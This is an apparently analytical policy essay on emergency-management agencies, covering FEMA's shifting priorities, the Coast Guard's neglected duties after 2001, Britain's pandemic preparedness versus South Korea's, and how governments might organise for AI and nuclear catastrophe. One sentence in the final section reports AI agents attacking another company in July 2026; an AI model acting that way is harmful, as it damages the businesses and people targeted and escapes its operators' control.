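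Between January 1953 and June 1964, preparedness officials coordinated federal help after 180 major disasters, almost half of them floods. But Roberts, a political scientist, concludes that this work was small compared with preparation for nuclear war. The agencies gave most of their attention to nuclear war, which they never faced, even though they dealt with floods several times a year.

The emphasis on nuclear war did not bring steady funding. Spending on civil defence reached nearly $600 million in 1961, when President Kennedy responded to a crisis over Berlin, but in most years from 1951 to 1973 it was between $100 million and $300 million (all in 1977 dollars). By the 1970s Congress was providing about $100 million a year. Long-range missiles had cut the warning time from hours to minutes, and many strategists thought deterrence made civil defence pointless. Americans were preparing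 less for an attack even as the Soviet arsenal grew, so spending followed political opinion more closely than the size of the threat.

Meanwhile, several high-profile disasters and pressure from state and local governments made Congress pay more attention to natural hazards. Congress let the Pentagon's civil defence agency adopt "dual use", preparing for both natural disasters and attack. In 1976 it amended the civil defence law to recognise that civil defence organisations could also help after natural disasters, provided this did not harm their preparations for attack. Roberts found that allowing dual use had little immediate effect, though later officials built on it.

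### FEMA and nuclear attack, 1979–1992

President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining the Pentagon's civil defence agency with more than 100 disaster programmes, which answered to 20 congressional committees. To satisfy the committees and interest groups, the plan also moved each programme's political appointees to FEMA. This left the agency with isolated divisions, each with its own supporters in Congress.

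FEMA's early years are the best American example of a broad mandate spreading an agency's attention thinly. Its staff came from civil defence, disaster relief and fire prevention, and each profession had different habits. The civil defence staff tended to have seniority, and the disaster relief staff were used to working closely with the White House. FEMA's first director, John Macy, tried to build one system for everything from small accidents to nuclear war, while divisions within the agency pressed to prioritise earthquakes, fires or civil defence.

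The emphasis changed when Ronald Reagan became President. FEMA proposed a seven-year civil defence plan costing $4.2 billion, an average of $600 million a year. Louis Giuffrida, whom Reagan appointed as director in 1981, had run a counterterrorism training centre in California and wanted FEMA to have a role in national security. He asked FEMA's lawyer whether he could rename the agency the "Office of Civil Defense", but he could not because the name was set in law.

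Congress soon lost interest in the plan. In *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?*, the Heritage Foundation complained that a budget cut had in effect ended plans to evacuate Americans from high-risk areas during a crisis, and had sharply reduced or stopped work on fallout shelters. The foundation wanted more civil defence, so it had reason to stress the damage, but its complaint shows that even supporters of Reagan's policy thought the public was losing protection.

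Preparations to protect the government apparently fared better. According to *FEMA, the man-made disaster*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, FEMA had always spent more than half its budget on protecting officials and agencies from nuclear attack. This is hard to reconcile with its published budget. At a U.S. Congress hearing on the 1993 budget, FEMA asked for $436 million to run its programmes and $292 million for disaster relief. Half of the total would be $364 million, or 83% of the money for programmes. The claim is easier to believe if it excludes disaster relief, because half would then be $218 million.

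If the claim is even roughly right, FEMA could concentrate on nuclear war and still do little to help most people survive one. An agency may spend most of its budget on one threat yet neglect much of the work it requires.

### Hurricane Andrew and the 1990s reforms

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992. At first people were relieved that the most crowded parts of Greater Miami had escaped the worst of the storm. According to *Coping with Catastrophe*, a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, officials eventually realised that an area with about 250,000 people had suffered a major disaster.

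FEMA was already unpopular, and a congressional committee had called it a "federal turkey farm". One member of Congress proposed abolishing it, and another wanted to cut its political appointees from 34 to five. President Clinton chose James Lee Witt as director in 1993. That November FEMA reorganised its 2,500 employees into five directorates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA and Disaster Relief*.

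Roberts argues that Witt earned FEMA a good reputation by giving it one clear mission, the all-hazards approach, and by serving the interests of politicians. "Disasters are political events", Witt told senators, and members of Congress were happy to take credit when help arrived quickly. Roberts interviewed 23 current or former senior FEMA officials and other emergency managers, and all but one brought up the all-hazards approach unprompted. Roberts also compared favourable and unfavourable newspaper editorials about the agency and found that its image improved after the reorganisation.

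This is good evidence of what officials believed and how outsiders saw FEMA, but weaker evidence of how well it performed. Roberts acknowledges that federal disaster spending also rose, that Witt's deputies deserve as much credit as Witt, and that no catastrophic disaster happened in Witt's eight years.

In practice, the all-hazards approach of the 1990s meant mainly natural disasters. Roberts thinks this followed from looking for shared tasks, because many natural disasters follow a predictable course and call for those tasks, whereas nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks are rare and require specialist preparation. In 1994, after the Cold War had ended, Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act. FEMA, which had previously focused on a nuclear attack that never came, now focused on the natural disasters it handled every year.

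Excluding an emergency reserve, disaster relief was a slightly smaller share of FEMA's 1999 budget request than of its 1993 request. For 1999, Clinton requested $3.1 billion for FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service (1998). About 83% was for disaster relief, compared with 40% in the 1993 request. But most of the relief money in 1999 was a $2.3 billion reserve, available only if the President and Congress declared an emergency. Without the reserve, relief was 36% of the request. Disaster relief also pays for recovery, so its share of the budget is a poor guide to what staff were preparing for.

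### Homeland security and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA joined DHS on 1 March 2003. It brought about 2,600 full-time posts and a reserve of 3,000 to 4,000 disaster workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security*. DHS had about 180,000 employees, so FEMA's full-time posts made up less than 2% of the department.

Before FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security, Representative Don Young warned that a Secretary who wanted to concentrate on terrorism could take resources from FEMA's other missions. The Brookings Institution expected FEMA to get better at dealing with terrorism and worse at dealing with natural disasters. James Lee Witt also opposed the move.

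Terrorism soon dominated the federal grant programme. Fire departments had, on average, only enough radios for half the firefighters on a shift, while a small county in North Dakota bought more biochemical suits than it had police officers. Perrow reports that homeland security grants came to $61 a person in Wyoming, $25 in New York and $14 in California. The formula divided 40% of the money equally among the states, whatever their population or risk. The Senate, where small states have as many votes as large ones, had spread the money around the country.

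Congress also created a separate grant for cities under high threat. New York was supposed to get 25% of a $100 million fund, but its share fell to 7% after more cities joined, which Perrow presents as a loss to politics. But the fund also grew to $675 million, so New York's grant rose from the planned $25 million to about $47 million. In December 2004 DHS adopted a formula that matched the actual threats more closely, and the city's grant rose to $208 million.

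FEMA's experience is harder to interpret. In September 2004, Roberts argued that the agency had resisted pressure to make counterterrorism its priority. Political leaders had ordered a new, terrorism-centred way of responding to disasters but then changed their minds, which Roberts attributed to FEMA's reputation for handling natural disasters. Less than a year later, the federal response to Hurricane Katrina was badly organised. Perrow thinks FEMA's move to DHS, the emphasis on terrorism and the Bush administration's inattention to natural disasters plausibly account for much of the failure.

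Both accounts could be partly right. FEMA may have kept its formal mission while losing money, staff and influence. Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that its base budget was eroding before Katrina. Reputation also protects work on hurricanes much more than work on nuclear war or AI, because an agency earns it by doing well at things the public sees often.

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 made it FEMA's primary mission to protect the country from "all hazards, including natural disasters, acts of terrorism, and other man-made disasters", as the Center for Progressive Reform notes. Nuclear war and an AI catastrophe both fit that description. The mission clause calls for a "risk-based" system but does not specify how much effort each hazard should get.

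### The Coast Guard's other duties

The most detailed figures on neglect are for the Coast Guard, which joined DHS along with FEMA. Besides guarding ports, it rescues people at sea, inspects ships, prevents oil spills and protects fisheries. Before September 2001, it spent 62% of its hours on missions other than homeland security.

Cuéllar, a law professor who worked on the design of DHS with the political scientists Dara Cohen and Barry Weingast, reports large falls in this work:

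| Coast Guard activity | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours protecting marine life and fisheries | Down by a third |
| Hours on marine safety | Down 43% |
| Hours on environmental protection | Down 64% |
| Yearly spending on environmental protection, 2001–2005 | From over $250 million to under $150 million |

Cuéllar also cites a 1,200% rise in hours spent on homeland security by 2005. That figure must cover only part of the category, probably a specific activity such as port security. If homeland security as a whole took up 38% of hours beforehand, a 1,200% rise would have required about five times as many hours as the entire Coast Guard had been working.

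The hours had already fallen by March 2003, when the Coast Guard moved to DHS, so the merger did not cause the drop. The terrorist attacks had already changed what the Coast Guard's leaders and political overseers wanted from it. Its output of safety and environmental regulations also fell mostly before the merger, from an average of 3.8 a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration to 2.6 in the first two years under Bush and about two after it joined DHS. However, the Coast Guard had issued about one economically significant rule of this kind a year before the merger, and it issued none in its first four years in DHS.

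Across DHS, the share of resources going to missions other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while the regular budget stayed nearly flat. If the budget was constant, these missions lost three quarters of their money. Officials may have caused part of the fall by relabelling old work as homeland security, but Cuéllar thinks this was difficult because the administration defined the term narrowly, to mean mainly counterterrorism.

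Weak performance measures made the neglect harder to see. The Coast Guard judged its protection of marine life by the percentage of fishing crews who obeyed the rules among the boats it boarded. If inspectors found 96 of 100 crews obeying the rules one year and 49 of 50 the next, reported compliance would rise from 96% to 98% even though they had done half as many inspections.

Drawing on his work with Cohen and Weingast, Cuéllar argues that politicians can use a reorganisation to weaken duties they would not dare abolish. The Bush administration put the whole Coast Guard in DHS, gave it more security work and at first insisted that the new department should cost no more than its parts had cost separately. The administration created DHS offices to look after privacy and narcotics enforcement, but none for the environment or marine safety.

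Congress had done something similar to the federal firearms bureau. From 1973 to 1994, the number of licensed gun dealers rose from about 152,000 to 251,000, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. The average number of dealers per inspector rose from about 184 to 314, and Congress kept adding other duties.

If Cuéllar is right, some neglect is intentional, and better measurement would not fix it. But the evidence of intent is weaker for DHS than for the firearms bureau. President Bush at first resisted creating the department, and his former adviser Richard Clarke thought he gave in mainly because Congress was about to pass a version named after a political opponent, Senator Joseph Lieberman.

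### Captured or spread thin?

The American record contains more capture than dilution. It also contradicts the theory's simplest prediction, that agencies will always prioritize the work that real events test most often.

| Period | Main priority | How often real events tested that work | Work that lost out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Nuclear attack | Never | Natural disasters |
| Early 1980s | Nuclear attack and terrorism | Never, or rarely | Natural disasters |
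| 1993–2001 | Natural disasters | Every year | Nuclear attack |
| 2001–2005 | Terrorism | Rarely | Fisheries, pollution and probably natural disasters |

Only the period from 1993 to 2001 fits that prediction. The model can explain the other periods if politicians reward activity instead of results. Pamphlets and shelters were easy to count, but nobody could tell whether the civil defence programme would save lives in a nuclear war. After 2001, officials could likewise count grants and protective suits without knowing whether these had made an attack less likely.

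Fear of AI could have the same effect. After a frightening incident, an all-hazards agency might rush into AI work that looked impressive, then lose interest when public attention moved on, as happened with civil defence after Kennedy. A system to protect the public from a rare catastrophe needs steady maintenance for decades, and none of these periods of enthusiasm lasted that long.

Dilution mattered most when an agency was new. FEMA's divisions worked independently of one another in its first years, and DHS's leaders had to answer to many people. When a commission studied the issue before September 2001, 88 congressional committees and subcommittees had some responsibility for fighting terrorism. In DHS's first year, Secretary Tom Ridge and his senior assistants testified to Congress 160 times, and the department gave more than 1,300 briefings. Committees could defend their favourite programmes,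 but this did not protect every mission equally, and counterterrorism still took the largest share of new attention.

### Leadership, autonomy and money

These failures may have causes other than a broad mandate. Roberts's *Private Choices, Public Harms* lists several, including politicisation, privatisation and deference to states and local governments. For Katrina, the main alternative explanations are poor leadership, lost autonomy and too little money.

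Leadership clearly mattered. FEMA was an independent agency with a broad mandate in both 1992 and 1996, but its reputation improved greatly in between, which counts against the idea that a broad mandate makes failure inevitable. Yet Witt succeeded partly by concentrating on natural disasters, so FEMA's work became narrower than its mandate. Good leadership may have improved the agency's response to hurricanes while leaving the country no better prepared for nuclear war. By the time of Katrina, inexperienced political appointees held many senior positions.

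FEMA also lost its direct line to the President when it joined DHS. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, blames the added bureaucracy and overlapping oversight. Lost autonomy can't be the whole explanation, because FEMA was independent in the 1980s and still became known for failure. But autonomy continues to concern former administrators. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) interviewed them about FEMA's future, one of the first issues was whether it should stay in DHS.

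The libertarian Cato Institute goes further, arguing that a central government usually has neither the incentive nor the information to coordinate disaster relief well. That argument would apply equally to specialist and broad agencies. It is hard to reconcile with FEMA's improvement under Witt, unless the improvement came mostly from good luck and more generous spending.

The effects of underfunding are harder to separate from those of a broad mandate. Perrow points out that an efficient agency already uses every dollar it has, so a new duty without new funding must take resources from the old ones. In Pittsburgh, homeland security grew from 10% to 50% of the Coast Guard's activity, and the Coast Guard cut back on helping boaters and directing river traffic. More funding might have preserved this work. The Bush administration initially refused to pay for both the old and new duties, which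 made the broad mandate much more harmful than it needed to be.

We can't tell from Katrina which explanation is best, because FEMA had acquired new leaders, a new parent department and a new political priority within a few years. Comparing it with the Coast Guard helps a little. The Coast Guard belonged to the same department, had at least as many competing missions and had also suffered cuts, but it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. Its crews regularly rescue people from the water, so the hurricane required them to do more of what they already practised. A nuclear war or an AI catastrophe would require many things that no agency practises in its daily work.

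## Does putting a risk on a national list lead to preparation?

A government can keep a risk near the top of its national list for years and still not prepare for it. British officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's gravest risks for more than a decade when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. But they had planned for influenza, had not acted on most of the lessons from their main exercise, and had moved staff to other work. South Korea was much better prepared because an outbreak in 2015 had led it to change its laws and strengthen its public health agency. Britain has since reformed its system, but a House of Lords committee still found the country underprepared in November 2026.

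### Planning for the wrong disease

In the 2019 national assessment, officials warned ministers that pandemic influenza could, in the worst case, make half the UK population ill and kill 2.5% of those who fell ill, or about 820,000 people. That is nearly four times the roughly 211,000 people COVID-19 had killed in the UK by January 2023.

Britain's risk assessors were mistaken about the type of disease. They assessed other new infections separately and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people, according to a Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2023). In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a Lords inquiry into extreme risks, said the head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had told his committee that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a "gold standard".

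Planners expected pandemic influenza to spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on treating the sick, managing deaths and buying a vaccine. Governments can sometimes contain a coronavirus by testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them, but Britain was not ready to do this on a national scale. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, lists five flaws that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in the assessment and planning:

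- officials relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza;
- they planned for the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread;
- they did not adequately consider how one risk can set off others;
- they underestimated long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people;
- they did not connect the assessment closely enough to a strategy for dealing with the risk.

A government can keep improving its list of risks without becoming better prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) compares the worst-case scenarios in the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Throughout that period, the government's only pandemic strategy was an influenza strategy it had written in 2011.

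Listing the risk still had some effect. The government stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment, and drafted emergency legislation that later helped it write the Coronavirus Act 2020. But it had chosen the equipment with influenza in mind, and the BBC reported in 2020 that the stockpile contained no gowns.

### The lessons of Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the government rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the British response, when officials had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it. An exercise document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) divides a pandemic response into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Cygnus focused on treatment and escalation. Participants therefore practised coping with overloaded hospitals but did not practise finding the first cases and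 stopping the spread, the most urgent task in early 2020.

The exercise exposed serious weaknesses. Local responders lacked joint plans and could not meet demand for health care, social care and dealing with the dead, according to the lessons report published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The final report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Yet the Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations when COVID-19 struck more than three years later. Whitehall had also kept the lessons secret from local government, according to evidence reported by Peters in *The MJ*, a magazine for councils.

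Officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which had hit South Korea the year before. Participants asked for a briefing paper on South Korea's response and for options on quarantine. The government kept its influenza strategy and did not release the exercise report until 2021.

### Staff and responsibility

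In 2018 and 2019 officials had to prepare for food, fuel and medicine shortages in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the Inquiry found that this work, called Operation Yellowhammer, diverted resources from pandemic preparedness and took priority over carrying out the Cygnus recommendations. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in 2021 that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for a no-deal exit.

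That was 60% of the unit. An all-hazards office can usefully move people to the most urgent problem quickly, but nobody had reserved staff for pandemic work when this happened. However, Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that no-deal planning kept intensive care units from running out of medicines in the pandemic. Hancock had an interest in defending the government's record, but the claim is plausible because both emergencies threatened the same supply chains.

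The health department was responsible for pandemic planning, but a pandemic also closes schools, borders and businesses, which other departments oversee. Coussins, who chairs the Lords committee on resilience, quotes the Inquiry's description of the emergency planning structures as "labyrinthine in their complexity". Sharing responsibility so widely makes it hard to blame anyone for work that isn't done.

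Better planning would not have solved everything, because emergency planners can't quickly fix some of the problems the Inquiry cited. Starmer (2024), who was Prime Minister when the Inquiry reported, told Parliament that it also cited struggling public services, poor general health and inequality.

### The Inquiry's recommendations

Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, made ten recommendations in July 2024 and gave the UK's four governments six months to reply (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *About this module*). The UK Government (2025) responded in January 2025 that it "broadly agrees", but it rejected or postponed some of the largest changes. The table covers the nine recommendations that bear on preparing for many risks and omits the tenth, which concerned data and research for pandemics. A "whole-system" emergency is one that affects all of society and government at once, and a "red team" is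 a group that challenges official plans.

| What the Inquiry wanted | Government reply, January 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One ministerial committee, chaired by the leader or deputy leader, and one group of senior officials | Set up both, with a Cabinet Office minister as chair of the committee | A new Cabinet Office directorate combines long-term resilience and crisis response |
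| No lead departments for whole-system emergencies; Cabinet Office in charge | Kept lead departments, with a larger Cabinet Office role | Same model, with new guidance |
| Several scenarios for each kind of risk | Agreed, but kept one worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities | Method under review, with changes from 2027 |
| One UK-wide strategy | Called it "unwieldy" and promised a resilience strategy instead | Resilience Action Plan, published July 2025 |
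| A pandemic exercise at least every three years | Planned one for 2025, without accepting the interval | Exercise Pegasus completed |
| Exercise findings within three months, and an action plan within six | Agreed to publish for the largest exercises, but warned that this could take 12 months | Pegasus report due in winter 2026 |
| A report to Parliament at least every three years, with costs and benefits | Kept its existing annual statement | Statement made in July 2026 |
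| Red teams from outside the civil service | Agreed to use red teams more | First red-team review of national capabilities |
| An independent statutory body | Undecided | One pilot of independent review panels |

The government had a reasonable argument for keeping lead departments. The health department knows more about disease than the Cabinet Office does, and already works with hospitals and laboratories. A central office that took over the planning would have to build the same expertise or keep asking the department for help.

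But the Cabinet Office's larger role applies only to risks with a catastrophic impact score in the national assessment, so the score helps determine how much central leadership a risk receives. Pandemics qualify, and the classified scenario for a nuclear attack on Britain may too. Nuclear miscalculation between two other countries, which officials score as "significant", apparently does not, and neither does loss of control of an AI system, which has no public score.

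The government also promised to try ranking risks by how well prepared the country is, instead of by how likely they are. The Royal Academy of Engineering had suggested such a pilot in 2021, and the government's reply set 2026 as the date. This method could suit nuclear war and AI particularly well, because officials can assess preparedness even when nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood with much confidence. For loss of control of an AI system, they could check whether anyone has the authority to shut down a data centre at night.

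### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015, a South Korean man returned from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before doctors identified the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people, mostly inside hospitals, and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, which angered the public. South Korea's national audit board later investigated the response and called for disciplinary action against 16 officials.

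Parliament began changing the law within weeks, and other reforms followed over the next few years. South Korea:

- raised the head of its disease control agency to the rank of vice-minister;
- hired more outbreak investigators, opened a round-the-clock operations centre and built more isolation rooms;
- let investigators obtain phone-location and card-payment records, and required officials to publish where patients had been;
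- created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency.

In December 2019 the agency's experts rehearsed how they would respond if a family came home from China with an unexplained pneumonia. About seven weeks later, on 4 February 2020, regulators used the fast route to approve the first commercial COVID-19 test, when South Korea had fewer than 20 confirmed cases. By the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea (about 17 per million) and more than 70,000 in the UK (over 1,000 per million).

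The test approvals are the best evidence that the reforms helped. Officials discovered a specific weakness in 2015, changed the rules to fix it, and used the new rules when the next coronavirus arrived. Britain had identified weaknesses through exercises but had not fixed most of them.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that specialist bodies do better than broad ones. South Korea's previous epidemic, MERS, happened to resemble COVID-19, and Britain's influenza plan would have looked better if the pandemic had been influenza. South Koreans also remembered MERS and were used to wearing masks. New Zealand had no MERS outbreak, yet it recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 after closing its border and imposing a strict lockdown.

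South Korea also used both specialists and a general emergency body. As COVID-19 cases rose in February 2020, the Prime Minister took charge of a central disaster headquarters that handles many kinds of emergency. The disease agency supplied the expertise, while the headquarters coordinated ministries and local governments.

Better preparation for epidemics did not protect South Korea from all other disasters. In October 2022 a crowd crush in the Itaewon district of Seoul killed 159 people, and investigators blamed police and local officials for failing to plan for the crowds.

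### Britain's programme in 2026

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office implementation report published in July, describes the government's progress over the previous year. Pandemic planning has changed most. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, involved UK departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. Its initial findings informed a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, which sets out improvements up to 2030. Officials now plan for all five routes by which a disease can spread, including through the air, by contact and through insects.

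Funding has also increased. In its press release on the annual resilience statement to Parliament, the Cabinet Office put funding for the pandemic strategy at about £1 billion and for a network of biosecurity centres at £1.83 billion. Laboratories that study dangerous diseases would help with a natural pandemic or one engineered using AI, but would be little use after a nuclear attack.

The government's Home Defence Programme aligns military and civilian planning for war. Besides revising the classified War Books, officials will run an exercise called Albiston Shadow in 2027, which the government describes as the largest home defence exercise in decades. The exercise will test the response to "hybrid" attacks, which typically combine methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. Ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part. The exact scenario is secret, so outsiders cannot tell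 whether it includes a nuclear threat.

This programme started from a low base. In an April 2026 debate, a peer cited the House of Commons Defence Committee's finding that Britain "lacks a plan" for defending the homeland, and complained that official websites advised people about floods, fires and power cuts but not about where to go in a war (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Preparedness for War Debate*, 2026). In October the government began Be Ready, a three-year public campaign that included new advice on what households should store. The Cabinet Office presents the advice as help with temporary disruption to everyday services (*Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). Critics called the launch "lacklustre" (PoliticsHome, *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch*, 2026).

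Many of the other achievements in the July report are strategies, guidance and training courses. For example, more than 4,500 civil servants have taken crisis management courses since 2023. Training on this scale is useful, but it is not evidence that hospitals have enough beds or that the power grid could restart after a national failure.

The red-team review comes closer to answering such questions. Challengers measured all 23 of the government's emergency capabilities against its worst-case scenarios. Officials say they are acting on the findings, but the review is internal, so Parliament cannot check which capabilities were weakest or whether they have improved. Officials have also run a similar assessment of local areas, covering subjects such as evacuation, fuel shortages, cyberattacks and excess deaths.

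### What the Lords found in 2021 and 2026

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, under Lord Arbuthnot, looked at these problems before the Inquiry reported, and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The committee thought the government's approach was too centralised and secretive and had left the country vulnerable, according to Resilience First (2021). It wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to produce independent analysis.

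Lord Browne, a member of the committee, said in 2023 that the government had accepted all but two of the report's recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). But the exceptions and delays matter more than the number accepted. In its formal response, the UK Government folded the proposed office and risk officer into a wider programme of reform. A speaker at a later parliamentary hearing complained that nobody had created a suitably powerful chief risk officer (UK Parliament, transcript). The same speaker wanted somebody outside each department to oversee its work on a risk, and independent experts to check both the department and its overseer.

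At the 2023 debate, a minister promised more training and exercises and a National Security Council sub-committee for resilience, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The government also began making an annual statement to Parliament that year.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* in November 2026, almost five years after the first report. It found "dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks" with "resilience" in their titles, many overlapping and few connected. The committee wanted a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service. The 2021 committee had requested much the same, but without the minister. The government has five officials called Chief Resilience Officers, but they work in local areas under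 a trial scheme.

Medicine supplies are a more concrete test of preparation than the number of strategies. The committee found that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and that its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. Antibiotics would be needed in a pandemic, after a nuclear attack or during a long break in trade, so this weakness affects several listed risks. Six years after COVID-19 exposed its dependence on foreign suppliers, Britain was less able to make these drugs than before.

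The committee's other proposals include:

- a single national strategy, with common standards and measurable goals;
- legal status and reliable funding for local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area;
- compulsory stress tests for companies and public bodies;
- more domestic production and larger reserves of food, farm supplies and medicines;
- regular publication of Britain's performance against NATO's seven standards for civil preparedness.

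The Lords panel wanted the strategy within six months and funding for several years, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026). Ford (2026), in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning*, highlighted the finding that central government is holding back local preparation. Councils had made a similar complaint about Exercise Cygnus, whose lessons they never received.

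The committee also criticised the pace of legislation. Cyberattacks have been on the public register for years, yet a cybersecurity bill has been in development for more than five years. The peers thought the bill still fell short, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

The government does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December 2026. Governments normally answer Lords committees within two months, so a reply would be expected by mid-January 2027. Ten days after the report, the Cabinet Office issued its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page guide to what each department should do about the risks it leads on. Its length suggests that work on it began long before the Lords reported. The guide gives departments a common standard, but it keeps the lead department model and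 relies partly on self-assessment.

The public list of the lead department for each risk is also out of date. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) links to a list from August 2023, which predates the risks that officials added to the register in July 2026. Departments presumably know their own duties, but a local planner or a member of parliament may not know which department to question.

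### What has to follow a listing

Whether a government prepares for a risk it has listed seems to depend on five things: a named owner, money, a deadline, an exercise and an outside audit. The table applies them to pandemics.

| | UK in 2019 | South Korea in 2019 | UK in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Health department, among many overlapping bodies | Disease control agency, under a vice-minister | Health department, with a larger Cabinet Office role |
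| Money | Stockpiles chosen for influenza | More investigators and isolation rooms | About £1 billion for health protection |
| Deadline | None that officials had to meet | New legal duties, starting in 2015 | Better capabilities by 2030 |
| Exercise | Cygnus in 2016, with most recommendations unfinished | An unexplained pneumonia from China, in December | Pegasus in 2025, with the full report still to come |
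| Outside audit | No standing body to check progress | A public audit after MERS | A pilot of independent panels |

Before COVID-19, Britain had a department responsible for pandemic risk, some money and an exercise, Cygnus, but these were not enough. It lacked somebody outside the health department who would ask, in 2018, why most of the Cygnus recommendations were unfinished. Two countries are too few to prove that an auditor would have changed the outcome, particularly as South Korea had also just lived through an outbreak. But an auditor can keep asking about preparations after memory of an outbreak fades and the public loses interest.

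Outside assessments can also be wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which researchers compiled mainly from public documents, ranked Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness and South Korea ninth. An auditor who counts plans and laws may give a high mark to a country whose plans do not work. An auditor would learn more by watching an exercise and returning a year later to check whether the problems it revealed had been fixed.

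The government's new review panels could do this. It intends to have outside experts examine the plans for the most severe emergencies. It ran a pilot in December 2025, but the full programme had not started by July 2026. In a July debate published by Westminster Brief, a peer called for something stronger, an arm's-length body that would assess the government's work and report to Parliament every year.

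Preparation for war now has a programme, an exercise date and a department coordinating the plans, but most of it is secret and outsiders can't audit it. The science department is responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI system, but no deadline, national exercise or outside review of the response plans appears to be public. In the July implementation report, officials discuss AI mainly in terms of jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

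The government would also have few slots for an AI exercise. It planned one large national exercise a year from 2024 to 2028. If it ran a pandemic exercise every three years, as the Inquiry wanted, that would leave two exercises in each three-year period for the other 94 risks on the register and for AI.

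## Should one office handle AI and nuclear catastrophe, or should specialist bodies?

Specialist bodies are better placed to prevent AI and nuclear catastrophes than a single office, because they employ the experts and have access to secret information. They still need somebody at the centre of government to settle disputes between them and spot what they have all missed. Emergency agencies play little part in prevention. California has given its emergency office a role in overseeing AI, but when AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, the office concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

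Governments have four main designs to choose from:

- one office with authority over all catastrophic risks;
- separate specialist bodies, each responsible for one risk;
- a central coordinator, who leaves the work to specialists but decides who does what;
- an independent assessor, who checks everyone else's preparations and runs nothing.

### Who decides now

Only the President can order an American nuclear strike, and only the Prime Minister a British one. Defence ministries run the forces and the warning systems. Diplomats negotiate arms control, and two thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty. FEMA could advise a President on how many Americans would go hungry after a nuclear war, but it has no role in deciding whether to fight one.

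Authority over AI is less settled. No federal statute requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the Trump administration already requires approval in effect. A White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Commerce Department also has a specialist body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that tests models.

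| Decision or task | Who is responsible | Part played by emergency agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear strike | President or Prime Minister | None |
| Negotiating arms control | Heads of government and foreign ministries | None |
| Testing advanced AI models | Developers, CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute | None |
| Releasing a new AI model in the US | Developers, with informal federal approval | None |
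| Receiving AI incident reports in California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Full responsibility |
| Feeding and sheltering survivors | Emergency agencies and local government | Main responsibility |

### California's choice of an emergency office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including sending Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

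The law sets a low threshold for catastrophe. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An event that killed 51 people would count as moderate in the UK's National Risk Register.

The text of the law, as published by Counsel Stack, makes Cal OES mainly a recipient of information:

- It must review the incident reports that developers send, and may review those from the public.
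- It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.
- It must limit access to the risk summaries to staff who need them.
- From January 2027 it must publish an annual report on the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

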